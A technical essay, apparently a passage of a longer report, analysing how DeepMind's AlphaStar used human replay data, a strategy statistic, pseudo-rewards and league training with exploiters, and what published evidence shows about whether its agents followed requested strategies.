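Pseudo-rewards can also conflict with winning by rewarding the agent for delaying a win. DeepMind did not discount later rewards, so a win at minute 25 counted as much as a win at minute eight. Suppose an agent is about to win, but its z includes Carriers, which it has not built. If it wins 95% of the time by finishing now and 93% by building a Carrier first, waiting lowers its expected reward from the game's result by 0.04, since a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If the weighted pseudo-reward for the Carrier is larger than that, the agent should wait, although no sensible player would. The KL penalty discourages the delay because human players did not behave this way, but the two distances do not.

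### The KL penalty may steer as well

The KL penalty keeps the agent close to the supervised policy, which can take z as an input. The size of the penalty and the direction it pushes the agent therefore depend on whether DeepMind gave the supervised policy the agent's current z.

In the earlier Void Ray example, human players built a Stargate 30% of the time, and a request for Void Rays raised this to 89%. If the supervised policy receives the request, an agent that follows it by building a Stargate 89% of the time gets no penalty, and an agent that ignores it and stays at 30% gets a penalty of 0.97. If the supervised policy does not receive the request, the agent that ignores it gets no penalty, and the agent that follows it gets a penalty of 0.76.

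When the supervised policy is conditioned on z, the KL penalty encourages the agent to follow z at every decision, even in matches with no active pseudo-reward, provided the agent receives z in those matches. Without that conditioning, the penalty works against the pseudo-rewards at the decisions where following z matters most.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty only as a divergence from the supervised policy, which could mean that policy with or without z as an input. But they write that they condition the policy on z in both stages of training, and their notation for the policy always includes z. The more natural reading is therefore that the penalty compares the two networks on the same input. This also fits their stated purpose of preserving many human ways of playing during training, since a supervised policy without z would pull the agent towards the same mix of strategies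 in every match.

If this reading is right, any adherence to z that the trained agent shows could come from the pseudo-rewards, or from the agent never having moved far from a supervised policy that already followed z. Separating these causes would require training one agent with the KL penalty and z but no pseudo-rewards, and another with all three.

### What each use of human data added

DeepMind tested its uses of human data by adding them one at a time. The experiments used Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and training lasted 10¹⁰ steps. DeepMind trained only main agents, which played half their matches against themselves and half against earlier versions. It estimated each Elo rating from 11,000 full matches, on a scale where a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

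| Version | Elo | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Supervised policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the supervised policy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic z | 1,540 | 140 |

Without anything to keep the agent close to human play, reinforcement learning improved the supervised policy's rating by only 84 points. With the KL penalty, the gain was more than four times as large. This fits the explanation that an agent learning only from results quickly loses strategies it could have improved, though the ratings don't show which strategies the agents played.

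Adding z contributed another 140 points. By the two formulas that Vinyals and colleagues give, such a lead means winning 59% or 64% of matches, a modest advantage. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since 11,000 matches against roughly equal opponents leave an uncertainty of about 8 points. Differences between training runs could be larger, but the paper gives only one rating for each version, so we can't tell how much the gain would vary if DeepMind repeated the experiment.

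Removing the limit on how fast the agent could act lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, slightly more than removing z did. Vinyals and colleagues were surprised that faster agents were weaker. They suggest that these agents may have focused more on refining unit control than on learning diverse strategies. If so, both changes weakened the agent by reducing the variety of its strategies.

The 140-point gain depends on the choice of opponents. The 57 test opponents were 17 validation agents, each trained with z fixed to one hand-picked strategy, and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, half of them main agents that also trained with z. An agent that has practised many human openings against copies of itself is likely to do well against opponents that specialise in human openings. This was a reasonable test because DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to handle likely human play, but the gain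 may have been smaller against opponents with strategies that no human uses.

DeepMind added z in the last row, to an agent that already had the KL penalty, and did not report z without the penalty. The 140 points are therefore what z added to everything else, and z might have added more or less on its own. The last step also combined at least two changes, since the agent received z and earned pseudo-rewards for following it. Testing an agent that received z without pseudo-rewards would have shown how much each contributed.

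The gain also does not prove that the agent learned to respond to z. The agent imagined earlier, which ignored z and opened with aircraft in every game, would still collect most of the build-order reward if most requests were for aircraft. The pseudo-rewards would then pull it towards common human openings, which could make it stronger against human-like opponents even though changing z would not affect its play. The ratings would look the same in that case, though it is probably not what happened, because the supervised policy had some ability to use z from the start.

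The ablation was also much shorter than the full training. In the league, the system that updated each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps, and used each piece of data twice. The ablation covered between a twentieth and a tenth of that, depending on whether reused data is counted. With longer training, an agent without z would have had more time to forget openings but also more time to rediscover them, so the effect of z could have grown or shrunk.

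Liu and colleagues argue that AlphaStar uses human data in so many ways that it tends to imitate people instead of exploring new strategies. The ratings show that human data made the agent far stronger at this scale, so the objection doesn't hold for strength in these tests. It is more convincing about the range of strategies the agent explored. Every z came from a match that a human played, and the agent earned pseudo-rewards only for getting closer to such a match. If a strong strategy exists that no human has used, no z would have led the agent to it.

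### What the value functions can represent

The value functions predict two kinds of outcome, winning and matching a z taken from a human match. Because z is an input, one function can make predictions for many values of z. At the start of a match, for example, it could predict a different chance of winning for each opening. The paper does not describe using these predictions to choose an opening.

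This flexibility is limited to what z contains and how the two distances compare it. An agent could receive a request for any combination of the first 20 buildings and units, but a combination that no human played would be unlike the training data, and the prediction might be wrong. Other goals don't fit into z, such as attacking at exactly four minutes, making fifteen Void Rays instead of one, or winning while losing as few units as possible.

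DeepMind could have added such a goal by writing a new reward, adding a value function for it and training the agent further. It would also have needed to tell the policy when the goal applied, perhaps through another input. The existing value functions could not have been reused unchanged, because each had learned to predict one particular reward.

Training also fixes the balance between winning and following z. In real matches, AlphaStar no longer needs its value functions and uses only 55 million of its 139 million weights. The remaining policy has no setting for how strongly to follow z. A user could change z or set it to zero, but would have to retrain the agent to make it follow a cannon rush even when that meant losing, or abandon the rush as soon as the opponent scouted it.

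## League training: steered main agents and unsteered exploiters

AlphaStar's main agents could practise many strategies within one network because z specified which strategy to play. An earlier version, presented by DeepMind in January 2019, got its variety from many agents trained with different goals.

### A goal for each agent

For this earlier version, DeepMind gave each agent in the league its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a single rival, and another a range of rivals while building more of a particular unit. DeepMind adapted these objectives during the 14 days of training. It created new competitors by branching from existing ones, which it then froze.

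At the end, DeepMind drew agents from the league's Nash distribution, the mix of agents that is hardest to exploit, rather than picking a single winner. It used each agent only once, so the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who lost 5–0, faced a different network each game. He remarked that he had met different strategies in almost every game.

An objective only influenced what an agent learned, so a user who wanted a different strategy from this system would have to choose a different agent or train a new one. An objective could favour building more of a unit, which z cannot specify because its cumulative statistics record only whether the unit appeared. DeepMind's announcement gives no figure for how many more of the favoured unit such agents built.

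Keeping strategies in separate networks also wastes practice. If ten agents specialise in ten strategies and one gets better at retreating damaged units, the other nine don't benefit unless DeepMind replaces them with copies of it. The same improvement can help all ten strategies in a single network that takes the strategy as an input. But practising one strategy can overwrite what the network learned about another, so it has to keep practising all of them.

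### Twelve agents and almost 900 frozen players

For the published system, DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started from the supervised policy, with nothing carried over from earlier experiments. By the end, the league also held almost 900 frozen copies, called "players", that remained available as opponents.

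| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents | Itself, other main agents and all past players | Current and past main agents | All past players |
| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
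| Chance of a reset to the supervised policy at that point | None | 100% | 25% |

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) calculates from the published training speed that the main exploiters restarted about once a day and the league exploiters about every two days on average. The paper describes a StarCraft II agent that Tencent researchers built based on AlphaStar's methods.

Under these time limits, while a main agent adds two frozen copies to the league, the main exploiter of its race adds at least one and the two league exploiters add at least four. If all the agents trained at the same speed, exploiters made up at least 71% of the frozen players, and the main agents, which practised human strategies on request, were a minority.

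### How the league chose opponents

The simplest scheme is self-play, in which an agent plays its current self. It learns quickly but can go round in circles, dropping an old strategy and later losing to it. Fictitious self-play avoids this by drawing opponents equally from all past versions, but it wastes many matches on opponents that the agent almost always beats. DeepMind's variant, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), makes the draw depend on the results so far. Agent A meets the frozen player B with probability

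P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. The function f turns a win rate x into a weight. The default is (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that A struggles to beat, and a larger p favours them more strongly. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level.

Suppose A has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The table shows how often A would meet each one.

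| A's win rate | Equal draw | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

Vinyals and colleagues give the value of p only in their supplementary files. An open-source implementation of the league roles, DI-engine's *starcraft player*, uses p = 2 when it matches a main agent against strong exploiters.

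The weighting matters most when a weakness is rare. Suppose a main agent beats 899 players 99% of the time and loses to one specialist 95% of the time. If opponents were drawn with equal probability, the agent would face the specialist about once in 900 games and could have an excellent average without ever learning to stop it. With squared weights, the specialist would be the opponent in 91% of matches, so the agent would have to improve its worst result.

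The main agents played 35% of their matches as self-play and 50% under PFSP against all past players. The remaining 15% were PFSP matches against past main exploiters and older main agents they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these matches became self-play.

DeepMind compared matchmaking schemes in the same small setting as its tests of human data. The last column gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

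| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half current self | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a strong agent, but it forgot how to beat some of its old strategies. On average, at least one past version beat it more than half the time. Adding PFSP fixed this and slightly raised the agent's rating. The last column measures whether the agent could still beat its old strategies, not whether it could still play them when z specified one. An agent could do well on this measure with a single robust strategy.

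The matchmaking may also miss weaknesses that appear only under certain values of z, because its formula uses one win rate per pair of players. Suppose a main agent beats an opponent 90% of the time under most values of z but only 30% of the time when z specifies a cannon rush, which it does in a tenth of matches. The agent's overall win rate is 84%, so PFSP weights the opponent as fairly easy. If the league tracked cannon-rush matches separately, squaring the loss rate would give this opponent about 19 times as much weight when the agent was practising that opening.

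### How exploiters start again

A main exploiter that has just been reset is only as good as the supervised policy. The current main agents, after a few weeks of training, would beat it nearly every time, and it would learn little from those losses. In half its matches, and when its chance of winning is below 20%, it therefore plays past versions of the main agents, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting. If it beats the current main agent 1% of the time and a version from the first week 30% of the time, the older version gets 21 times as much weight. Once the exploiter is strong enough, it plays the current main agents.

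Resets provide variety because an agent rewarded only for winning tends to narrow its play. Suppose the supervised policy opens with a cannon rush in 5% of its matches, and the rush beats the current main agent 60% of the time while everything else wins 20%. In a crude model, each round of training multiplies the odds of the rush by 3, the ratio of the two win rates. After four rounds, the exploiter rushes in 81% of its matches.

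The exploiter has then found a weakness, and the main agent will keep playing against a frozen copy that exploits it. But the exploiter is now a poor starting point for finding other weaknesses, because it has hardly practised anything except the rush. A reset returns the rush to 5% and restores the rest of the human mix of strategies. If the main agent has meanwhile learned to stop cannon rushes, the next exploiter will probably specialise in something different. The variety comes from having many exploiters, each with a narrow specialty.

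DeepMind compares league training to a player practicing with friends. The friends don't need to be good against everyone, as long as they expose the player's flaws. Main exploiters expose flaws in the main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

### Who received a strategy

Main agents, by contrast, have to keep practising strategies that are not currently their best, so training rewards them for following a z drawn from human matches.

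The claim that only the main agents were steered is an interpretation, because Vinyals and colleagues describe the training in two ways. Their passage on exploration says that they train the main agents with pseudo-rewards to follow z. Their passage on the league says that the three types of agent differ only in their opponents, in when DeepMind freezes copies of them and in how likely they are to be reset. Taken literally, this would mean that exploiters received the pseudo-rewards too. The exploration passage is probably more reliable on this point because it is more specific, and the league passage probably describes how the league works, not every detail of training.

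Han and colleagues read it the same way, stating that only AlphaStar's main agents used z. Huang, Wu and colleagues agree in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 conference paper also from Tencent. They write that both types of exploiter trained unconditionally, and that the main agent received either a z from human data or zero. If they are right about the zeros, the main agents also trained unconditionally some of the time, which would explain how the unconditional policy became strong enough for the public server.

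These two statements are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because neither group worked on AlphaStar and the two papers share two authors. But both groups had to settle this question to rebuild AlphaStar's league and compare it with their own.

Human play still influenced the exploiters that were not given z. They started from the supervised policy, and the KL penalty applied to every agent. For an exploiter, the natural reference for that penalty is the supervised policy without z, which reproduces the general mix of human strategies. The penalty therefore pulled exploiters towards common human play, and only the reward for winning pulled them towards a specialist strategy.

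### How exploiters change the cost of following z

The previous calculations of when an agent benefits from ignoring z assumed a fixed win rate for each choice. In the league, the win rate depends on the opponents, and PFSP selects opponents that beat the agent.

Suppose a main agent conditioned on a cannon rush wins 50% of its matches against an ordinary opponent if it follows z and 60% if it doesn't. Against an exploiter that handles rushes well, it wins 10% if it follows z and 40% if it doesn't. If it meets both opponents equally often, following z lowers its expected win-loss reward by 0.40. If opponents are instead sampled with squared weights based on its win rates when it follows z, it meets the exploiter in 76% of these matches, and the reduction grows to 0.51. The pseudo-rewards don't increase to compensate, so better exploiters could lead the main agent to stop following z for the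 strategies that they counter best.

League training can also reward following z, because a varied opponent is harder to exploit. Suppose a main agent plays three openings equally often, and an exploiter beats one of them 95% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time. The exploiter wins 58% of its games overall, below the 70% it needs. If the main agent ignored z and always used the vulnerable opening, the exploiter would win 95% and easily reach its target. This protection requires the main agent to receive varied values of z in its matches against exploiters. That seems likely, but Vinyals and colleagues do not state it. It is unknown which effect was larger.

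### What exploiters added

DeepMind measured the exploiters' contribution by training three leagues for 10¹⁰ steps in the small Protoss setting. It rated the main agents by Elo and the whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each uses its best mix of agents.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
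|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a league can gain so much from specialists. If the first league has only a rock player and the second has rock and paper players, the second always plays paper and the first scores 0%. If the first league adds a scissors player and plays rock two thirds of the time, its score rises to 33%, counting a draw as half a win. The scissors player is no stronger than the others and loses to rock every time, but it makes paper risky for the second league.

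Population performance can therefore rise when the league gains useful specialists, even if its main agent does not improve. Elo is better evidence about the main agent. Adding exploiters raised its rating by 284 points in total, which DeepMind's two formulas convert to a win rate of 67% or 76% against the version without exploiters. The rating gain is about twice the 140 points gained by adding z in the same setting.

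The comparison favoured agents that had practised against league exploiters, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from early in the full training run. If the limit of 10¹⁰ steps applied to each agent, the leagues with exploiters also used more computing power in total, and a main exploiter had time for only two full attempts of 4 × 10⁹ steps and part of a third, unless it succeeded early. The test was therefore too short to show much about the variety that dozens of resets can produce.

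The baseline of 1,540 matches the rating of the agent with z, so DeepMind appears to have added the exploiters to a main agent that already received z. It did not report results for exploiters combined with a main agent without z. Exploiters might make z unnecessary by forcing the main agent to stay versatile, or they might work well only because z keeps it versatile. The reported ratings are not enough to tell which is true.

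### Robustness over 44 days

In the full league, the main exploiters became weaker over time, and Vinyals and colleagues see this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But a main exploiter gets about a day to catch up with an agent that has trained for weeks, so it may also fail because it runs out of time before it finds a weakness.

Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agents later in training, and they suggest that the computing power could have been used elsewhere. League exploiters kept improving, though they too restarted every two days on average. When Huang and colleagues reconstructed AlphaStar's league, both types of exploiter gradually lost the ability to counter their targets. They suspect that searching the whole strategy space without guidance becomes too difficult against strong opponents. Both groups later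 gave some exploiters strategies to follow.

According to Huang and colleagues, the published replays of AlphaStar's matches against people show Grandmaster players beating it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Exploiters started from human play, so they could in principle have found this weakness. They seem either not to have found it or not to have exploited it well enough to teach the main agents a reliable defence.

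### Three million cycles

The strongest evidence that exploiters and main agents played differently comes from matches between all the league's players. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles in these matches that involved at least one exploiter, and around 200 that involved only main agents.

The published chart shows only Protoss against Protoss, but the counts probably cover all three races. If a third of the 900 players were Protoss, those 300 or so could form at most about 1.1 million cycles.

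The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the league contained far fewer trios of main agents than trios with an exploiter. If 29% of the 900 players were main agents, as the time limits suggest, they formed about 2.8 million trios, and 0.007% of these were cycles. About 118 million trios had at least one exploiter, and 2.5% of those were cycles. By this estimate, cycles were around 350 times as common when an exploiter was involved.

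Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters, so the main agents improved steadily instead of cycling through the same strategies. Each exploiter was strong against some opponents and weak against others. Both results fit the agents' intended roles.

Following z could also explain the lack of cycles among main agents. Three specialists that each play only rock, only paper or only scissors form a perfect cycle, but three agents that each mix the moves equally win about half their decisive games against one another and form no cycle. A main agent that follows varied values of z similarly mixes its strategies. But an agent that ignores z would also show few cycles if it mixed its strategies at random, or if it played a single robust strategy and steadily improved at it. Of the three, only the agent that follows z would match the requested strategies other than by chance.

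### What the units reveal about obedience

DeepMind also tracked how many of each unit the Protoss agents built during the 44 days of training. The exploiters moved rapidly through different unit compositions, while the main agents' mix changed more gradually. Vinyals and colleagues interpret these shifts as a diverse strategic progression.

One would expect a stable mix from a main agent that follows requests drawn from the same human matches throughout training, but also from one that ignores z and always builds the same army. The averages can't distinguish these cases. An agent that builds ten Void Rays in half its matches and ten Immortals in the other half has the same averages as one that builds five of each in every match, although only the first could be following two different requests.

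Han and colleagues counted units in the replays of AlphaStar's matches against people and found that in games against Zerg, its Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens, apart from workers and support units.

The final version played only six such matches, all with z set to zero. They show how narrow the agent's range of builds was in that match-up without steering, but not whether it would have built something else if z had specified it.

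To calculate the build-order pseudo-reward, the training system measured the edit distance between the requested and the executed build order. Averaging these distances separately for each z, and comparing them with the distance when z was zero, would have shown which requests the main agents followed. Vinyals and colleagues do not report these averages in their main text or methods. Huang and colleagues, who tracked this distance in their own league, warn that a main agent given a particular z is not guaranteed to follow it.

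## AlphaStar tested with a fixed statistic and with none

DeepMind ran two tests that bear on how far the strategy statistic z controlled AlphaStar. It trained 17 validation agents, each with z fixed to one hand-picked strategy, to see whether the main agents could cope with opponents from outside the league. It also entered the main agents on Blizzard's public server, with z set to zero, to measure their strength against people. Neither test compared how one finished agent played under different values of z.

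### Seventeen agents with one request each

DeepMind trained AlphaStar's validation agents using only main agents, without exploiters, and fixed the strategy statistic z to a hand-curated set of interesting strategies, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. It kept these agents out of the league, so the main agents never practised against them.

The 17 agents trained on chosen values of z are the paper's best sign that z can specify a strategy. DeepMind used them as opponents that played particular human strategies, and it did not have to script a cannon rush or invent a special reward for Photon Cannons. If z had no effect on what an agent learned, the 17 would have played much alike and made a poor test of robustness. DeepMind could watch their matches, and it continued to treat them as distinct strategies. Still, the paper gives no edit distances for these agents and no count of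 how often the cannon-rush agent rushed. Vinyals and colleagues call them agents "trained to follow specific human strategies", which describes how they were trained, not how they played.

The validation agents are also better evidence about z as a training target than about z as an input. Each agent received the same z in every match, so the input could not help it tell one requested strategy from another, and the pseudo-reward always favoured the same build order. If DeepMind had cut the connection between z and the policy before training the cannon-rush agent, the agent would have started from the general human mix of strategies, which includes a few cannon rushes, and the pseudo-reward would have made those rushes increasingly common. After enough training, the agent might have rushed in nearly every match without ever using z as an input.

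The real system had this connection, and the supervised policy had already learned to use it, so the validation agents probably started out responding to the z they were given. But their later training did not reward them for continuing to respond to any other z. If a user gave the finished cannon-rush agent the z for early flying units, it might switch to aircraft, keep rushing or mix the two. All three would be consistent with what DeepMind published.

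The main agents trained on many values of z, so they are the ones that might switch strategy on request. Testers could have had a finished main agent play 160 matches with each of the 17 hand-picked values, then summarised every match in the same form as z and recorded which of the 17 requests it most resembled. Because each request appears equally often, an agent that ignored z would match its request 1 time in 17 on average, or about 6%, whether it always played the same opening or mixed several. A rate well above 6% would show that the agent responds to z. The test would take 2,720 matches, compared with the roughly 130 million that Vinyals and colleagues report using to analyse the league.

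### Counting the strategies that the main agents beat

DeepMind used the validation agents to track the main agents' progress over the 44 days of training. The published account of the result contradicts itself. In the chart's caption, Vinyals and colleagues define the value as the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and write that it increased steadily. Taken literally, this means the main agents lost to more and more of the validation agents as they trained.

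The chart's axis, however, is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and according to the main text the main agents did better against the validation agents over time. The caption also presents the rise as a sign of robustness, which makes sense only if the main agents were the winners. So the caption almost certainly reverses the winner and loser. The manuscript that Vinyals and colleagues released has the same wording, so the mistake did not come from the journal's editing. The mistake also appears in the list of figures in Choi's thesis.

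On the corrected reading, a main agent beats a strategy when it wins at least 81 of 160 games, so one that wins 81 games against each of the 17 validation agents scores 100%, the same as one that wins all 160. Leaving draws aside, a main agent with a true 50% chance of winning each game beats the strategy 47% of the time, and one with a 55% chance does so 88% of the time. A single step up or down on the chart, about 6 percentage points for one strategy, could therefore be chance, but a steady rise over several weeks is probably real.

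The rise shows that the main agents became stronger against opponents with human strategies, but not that they learned anything about those strategies in particular. If the validation agents stayed fixed while the main agents kept training, a main agent that only got better at controlling its army would also have beaten more of them.

Vinyals and colleagues call the validation agents' strategies unseen, but how unfamiliar they were depends on whether the main agents followed z. The main agents were given z from human matches and played at least 35% of their games against themselves. If they followed z, they had met cannon rushes from copies of themselves long before they met the validation agent that specialised in them. If they ignored it, the strategies were newer to them, and their improvement is more impressive. The chart is consistent with both possibilities.

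The validation agents may also have played their strategies poorly. If the cannon-rush agent trained only against itself and its earlier versions, like the agents in DeepMind's small experiments without exploiters, nearly all of its opponents were also rushing, so it rarely practised against players who scouted the rush and defended. A main agent could then beat the cannon-rush agent and still lose to a Grandmaster's cannon rush, as Huang and colleagues say happened in the online games.

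### Rated games with no request

On the public server, Battle.net, DeepMind used the unconditional policy, which runs without a strategy statistic. DeepMind (2019) explained in its October announcement that the agent for each race is a single neural network, so people played against the same network that had trained with these statistics.

DeepMind tested three snapshots of AlphaStar for each race, taken after imitation alone, after 27 days of league training and after 44 days. The snapshots played 30, 60 and 30 games per race respectively, or 360 in all. Most players had agreed to take part, and Blizzard's matchmaking system picked the opponents from among them. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names without knowing who its opponents were. It used four of the seven maps then in rotation, because Blizzard had changed the maps a few weeks earlier and DeepMind chose not to retrain.

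The midpoint agents lost their anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind ended that test while their ratings were still rising. For the final agents, it spread the games over several accounts and calculated the ratings itself from Blizzard's formula for the probability of winning. As a check, it applied the same calculation to the last 200 matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team, and got 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 reported by Battle.net.

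| Final agent | MMR | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three agents reached Grandmaster level, and Vinyals and colleagues place AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. By Blizzard's formula, 30 games leave a standard error of about 130 to 160 points, so the gap between the Protoss and Terran agents may be luck. The supervised policies had rated 3,607 for Protoss, 3,947 for Terran and 3,544 for Zerg. After league training, the final agents rated 2,100 to 2,700 points higher, a gain far too large to be luck. The unconditional policy therefore became much stronger, which fits the earlier inference that the main agents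 played some of their training matches without z.

These ratings measure how strong AlphaStar was when it chose its own strategy. They don't show whether the same network would have played a cannon rush on request, or how much weaker that would have made it.

Ten matches could have shown whether the final Protoss agent would open with a cannon rush on request. Suppose it does so in 5% of its matches when z is zero. If it ignored the request, the chance of seeing five or more rushes in ten matches would be below 1 in 10,000. Any loss of strength from the request would be much harder to measure, because the only result of a match is a win or a loss. A drop of 100 MMR lowers an even chance of winning to 43%. To detect that drop reliably, DeepMind would have needed about 1,600 matches, half with the request and half without, more than four times as many as it played online.

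Vinyals and colleagues don't explain why they left z out of these games, but someone who wanted the highest rating would have good reason to do so even if the agent followed z perfectly. A z taken from a replay records what one person did against one opponent, and AlphaStar would have received it before seeing anything of its new opponent. The replays also came from slightly older versions of the game than the one on the server. Without z, the agent could play whatever had won most often in training and change course after scouting.

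DeepMind gave up a way to make the agent less predictable. The network didn't learn from its online games, so an opponent who found a weakness could use it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their blind conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

An invented example shows what z could have added. Suppose the agent's favourite opening wins 60% of matches against strangers but only 30% against a regular opponent who has prepared for it, while two other openings each win 50% against anyone who hasn't prepared for them. If the operator requests one of the three at random before each match, and the agent follows the request, it wins about 53% against strangers and 43% against the regular opponent. The unconditional policy also varies its play, since it draws its actions at random, but its operator can't choose how much.

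### Units that the final agent no longer built

Vinyals and colleagues also compare the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built in games against themselves. They note that the supervised agent can build every unit but don't claim this for the final agent, which suggests that the final agent built a narrower range. Han and colleagues' finding that the final Zerg agent used only four kinds of fighting unit in its online games against Zerg also suggests a narrower range.

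Building a narrower range of units isn't necessarily a fault. The supervised agent copies people, who build some units that rarely help them win, and an agent trained to win will build fewer of those. Playing against itself narrows the range further, because the agent never needs the units that counter strategies it doesn't use.

If the final agent never builds Carriers when z is zero, it may have forgotten how to use them, or it may have learned that other units win more often and would still build Carriers and use them well if z listed them. DeepMind introduced z to preserve strategies that the agent would otherwise have dropped, so even if the method worked perfectly, the agent's play with z at zero could be narrow. Only setting z to request the other strategies could show whether the agent still had them.

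Vinyals and colleagues don't state which z the agents received in these games. If z was zero, the comparison shows what the agents preferred, but not whether z controlled them. If DeepMind drew z from human matches, as it did in training, the narrowing would be the strongest evidence in the paper against the agents following z, because some of those statistics would have included the missing units.

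### BlizzCon and what players noticed

In November 2019, AlphaStar played at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. Choi's thesis treats these matches as an additional evaluation after the published research. In a Team Liquid forum thread about a BlizzCon panel on AlphaStar (franzji, 2019), one member reported that AlphaStar had beaten Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Zerg professional and the 2018 world champion, 4–1, and linked to tweets by Wünsch. Another said that Sotala could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys.

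These forum posts are unverified, and their writers disagreed about the races. One described the matches as Zerg against Zerg, while another thought Protoss was involved. A 4–1 score is also weak evidence of strength, since it is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. None of the writers mentioned whether AlphaStar received a z.

Strong players commented on AlphaStar's variety and adaptability that autumn, but their comments were impressions from playing and watching it, not measurements, and they differed. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who had advised DeepMind, found its play so unusual that he questioned how much of the game professionals had explored. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha called AlphaStar impressive, but noted that it had lost one game to an unorthodox all-aircraft army. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the top player in the United Kingdom, thought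 it often failed to make the most efficient strategic decisions. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can play in a way that surprises professionals and still play that way in every match.

Viewers of the replays were harsher about adaptation. In the discussion that franzji joined, one member complained that AlphaStar would repeatedly walk into the same trap within a match, and described a Zerg player who had made it look stupid in a long game. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unexpected difficulty of comparing alphastar to humans* wrote that the agents on the public server scouted little, couldn't react properly to what they saw and didn't switch unit types mid-match. The same commenter recalled that in a match against Komincz, the January system had chased a flying transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at aircraft, when a single Phoenix would have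 solved the problem.

The complaint about scouting appeared in more than one place and is plausible given how the agents trained, although spectators tend to remember the strangest moments and the January system used neither z nor the published league. A pseudo-reward for a build order rewards the agent for constructing the listed buildings whatever the opponent is doing. An agent that spends many matches under such rewards has some reason to continue with its plan even when scouting reveals a problem with it. Because the policies with and without z share their weights, this habit could have affected play without z as well. This explanation is speculative, and the agents may also have scouted little because their league opponents rarely did anything that required a change of plan.

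Another commenter on the same post, a former Grandmaster-level player and coach, says that players think up new strategies between matches and refine them over dozens of practice games, until they have a mental decision tree that covers how to respond to most situations. A request to AlphaStar resembles the choice a player makes before a match, but it contains much less information. The statistic lists what one person built and omits what that person would have built if the opponent had played differently, so any adaptation to the opponent had to come from the policy.

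Wünsch thought AlphaStar's planning had improved. According to one forum member's account of the BlizzCon panel, he said it had become more patient, and the member took from the discussion that it played more strategically when its mechanics were weaker. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that the agent became weaker without its speed limit. Wünsch co-wrote the paper, so he was not a neutral judge, but he knew the agents better than any of the other players.

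None of these comments is evidence that AlphaStar disregarded z. In the games on the public server, it had no request to disregard.

### Whether anyone reported that agents ignored z

The paper by Vinyals and colleagues does not state, in its main text, methods or extended data, that trained agents ignored z or that they followed it reliably. The closest passages describe what training rewarded.

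DeepMind's researchers didn't report that the agents ignored z, which is weak evidence that the agents didn't ignore it altogether. The researchers worked with the system for a long time and used z to build the validation agents, so they would probably have noticed if it had no effect. If the agents ignored only part of z, such as the risky items of a build order, the researchers could more easily have left this unmentioned, because it might even have raised the ratings they reported.

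DeepMind published the replays of every game AlphaStar played online, so anyone can count what it built and how often it changed its opening. Those counts can't show whether it followed the strategy statistic z, because z was zero in every game.

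## Two other replay-trained agents steered by an input

DeepMind did not publish a test of how AlphaStar's supervised policy responded to different strategy statistics before reinforcement learning rewarded it for following them. Two other StarCraft II projects also trained policies to imitate human players, with an extra input taken from the replays and no reward for matching it. In the first, the input encoded the player's mix of army units, and the researchers measured what their agent built when they changed it. In the second, by DeepMind, the input was the player's rating.

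### A code for the mix of army units

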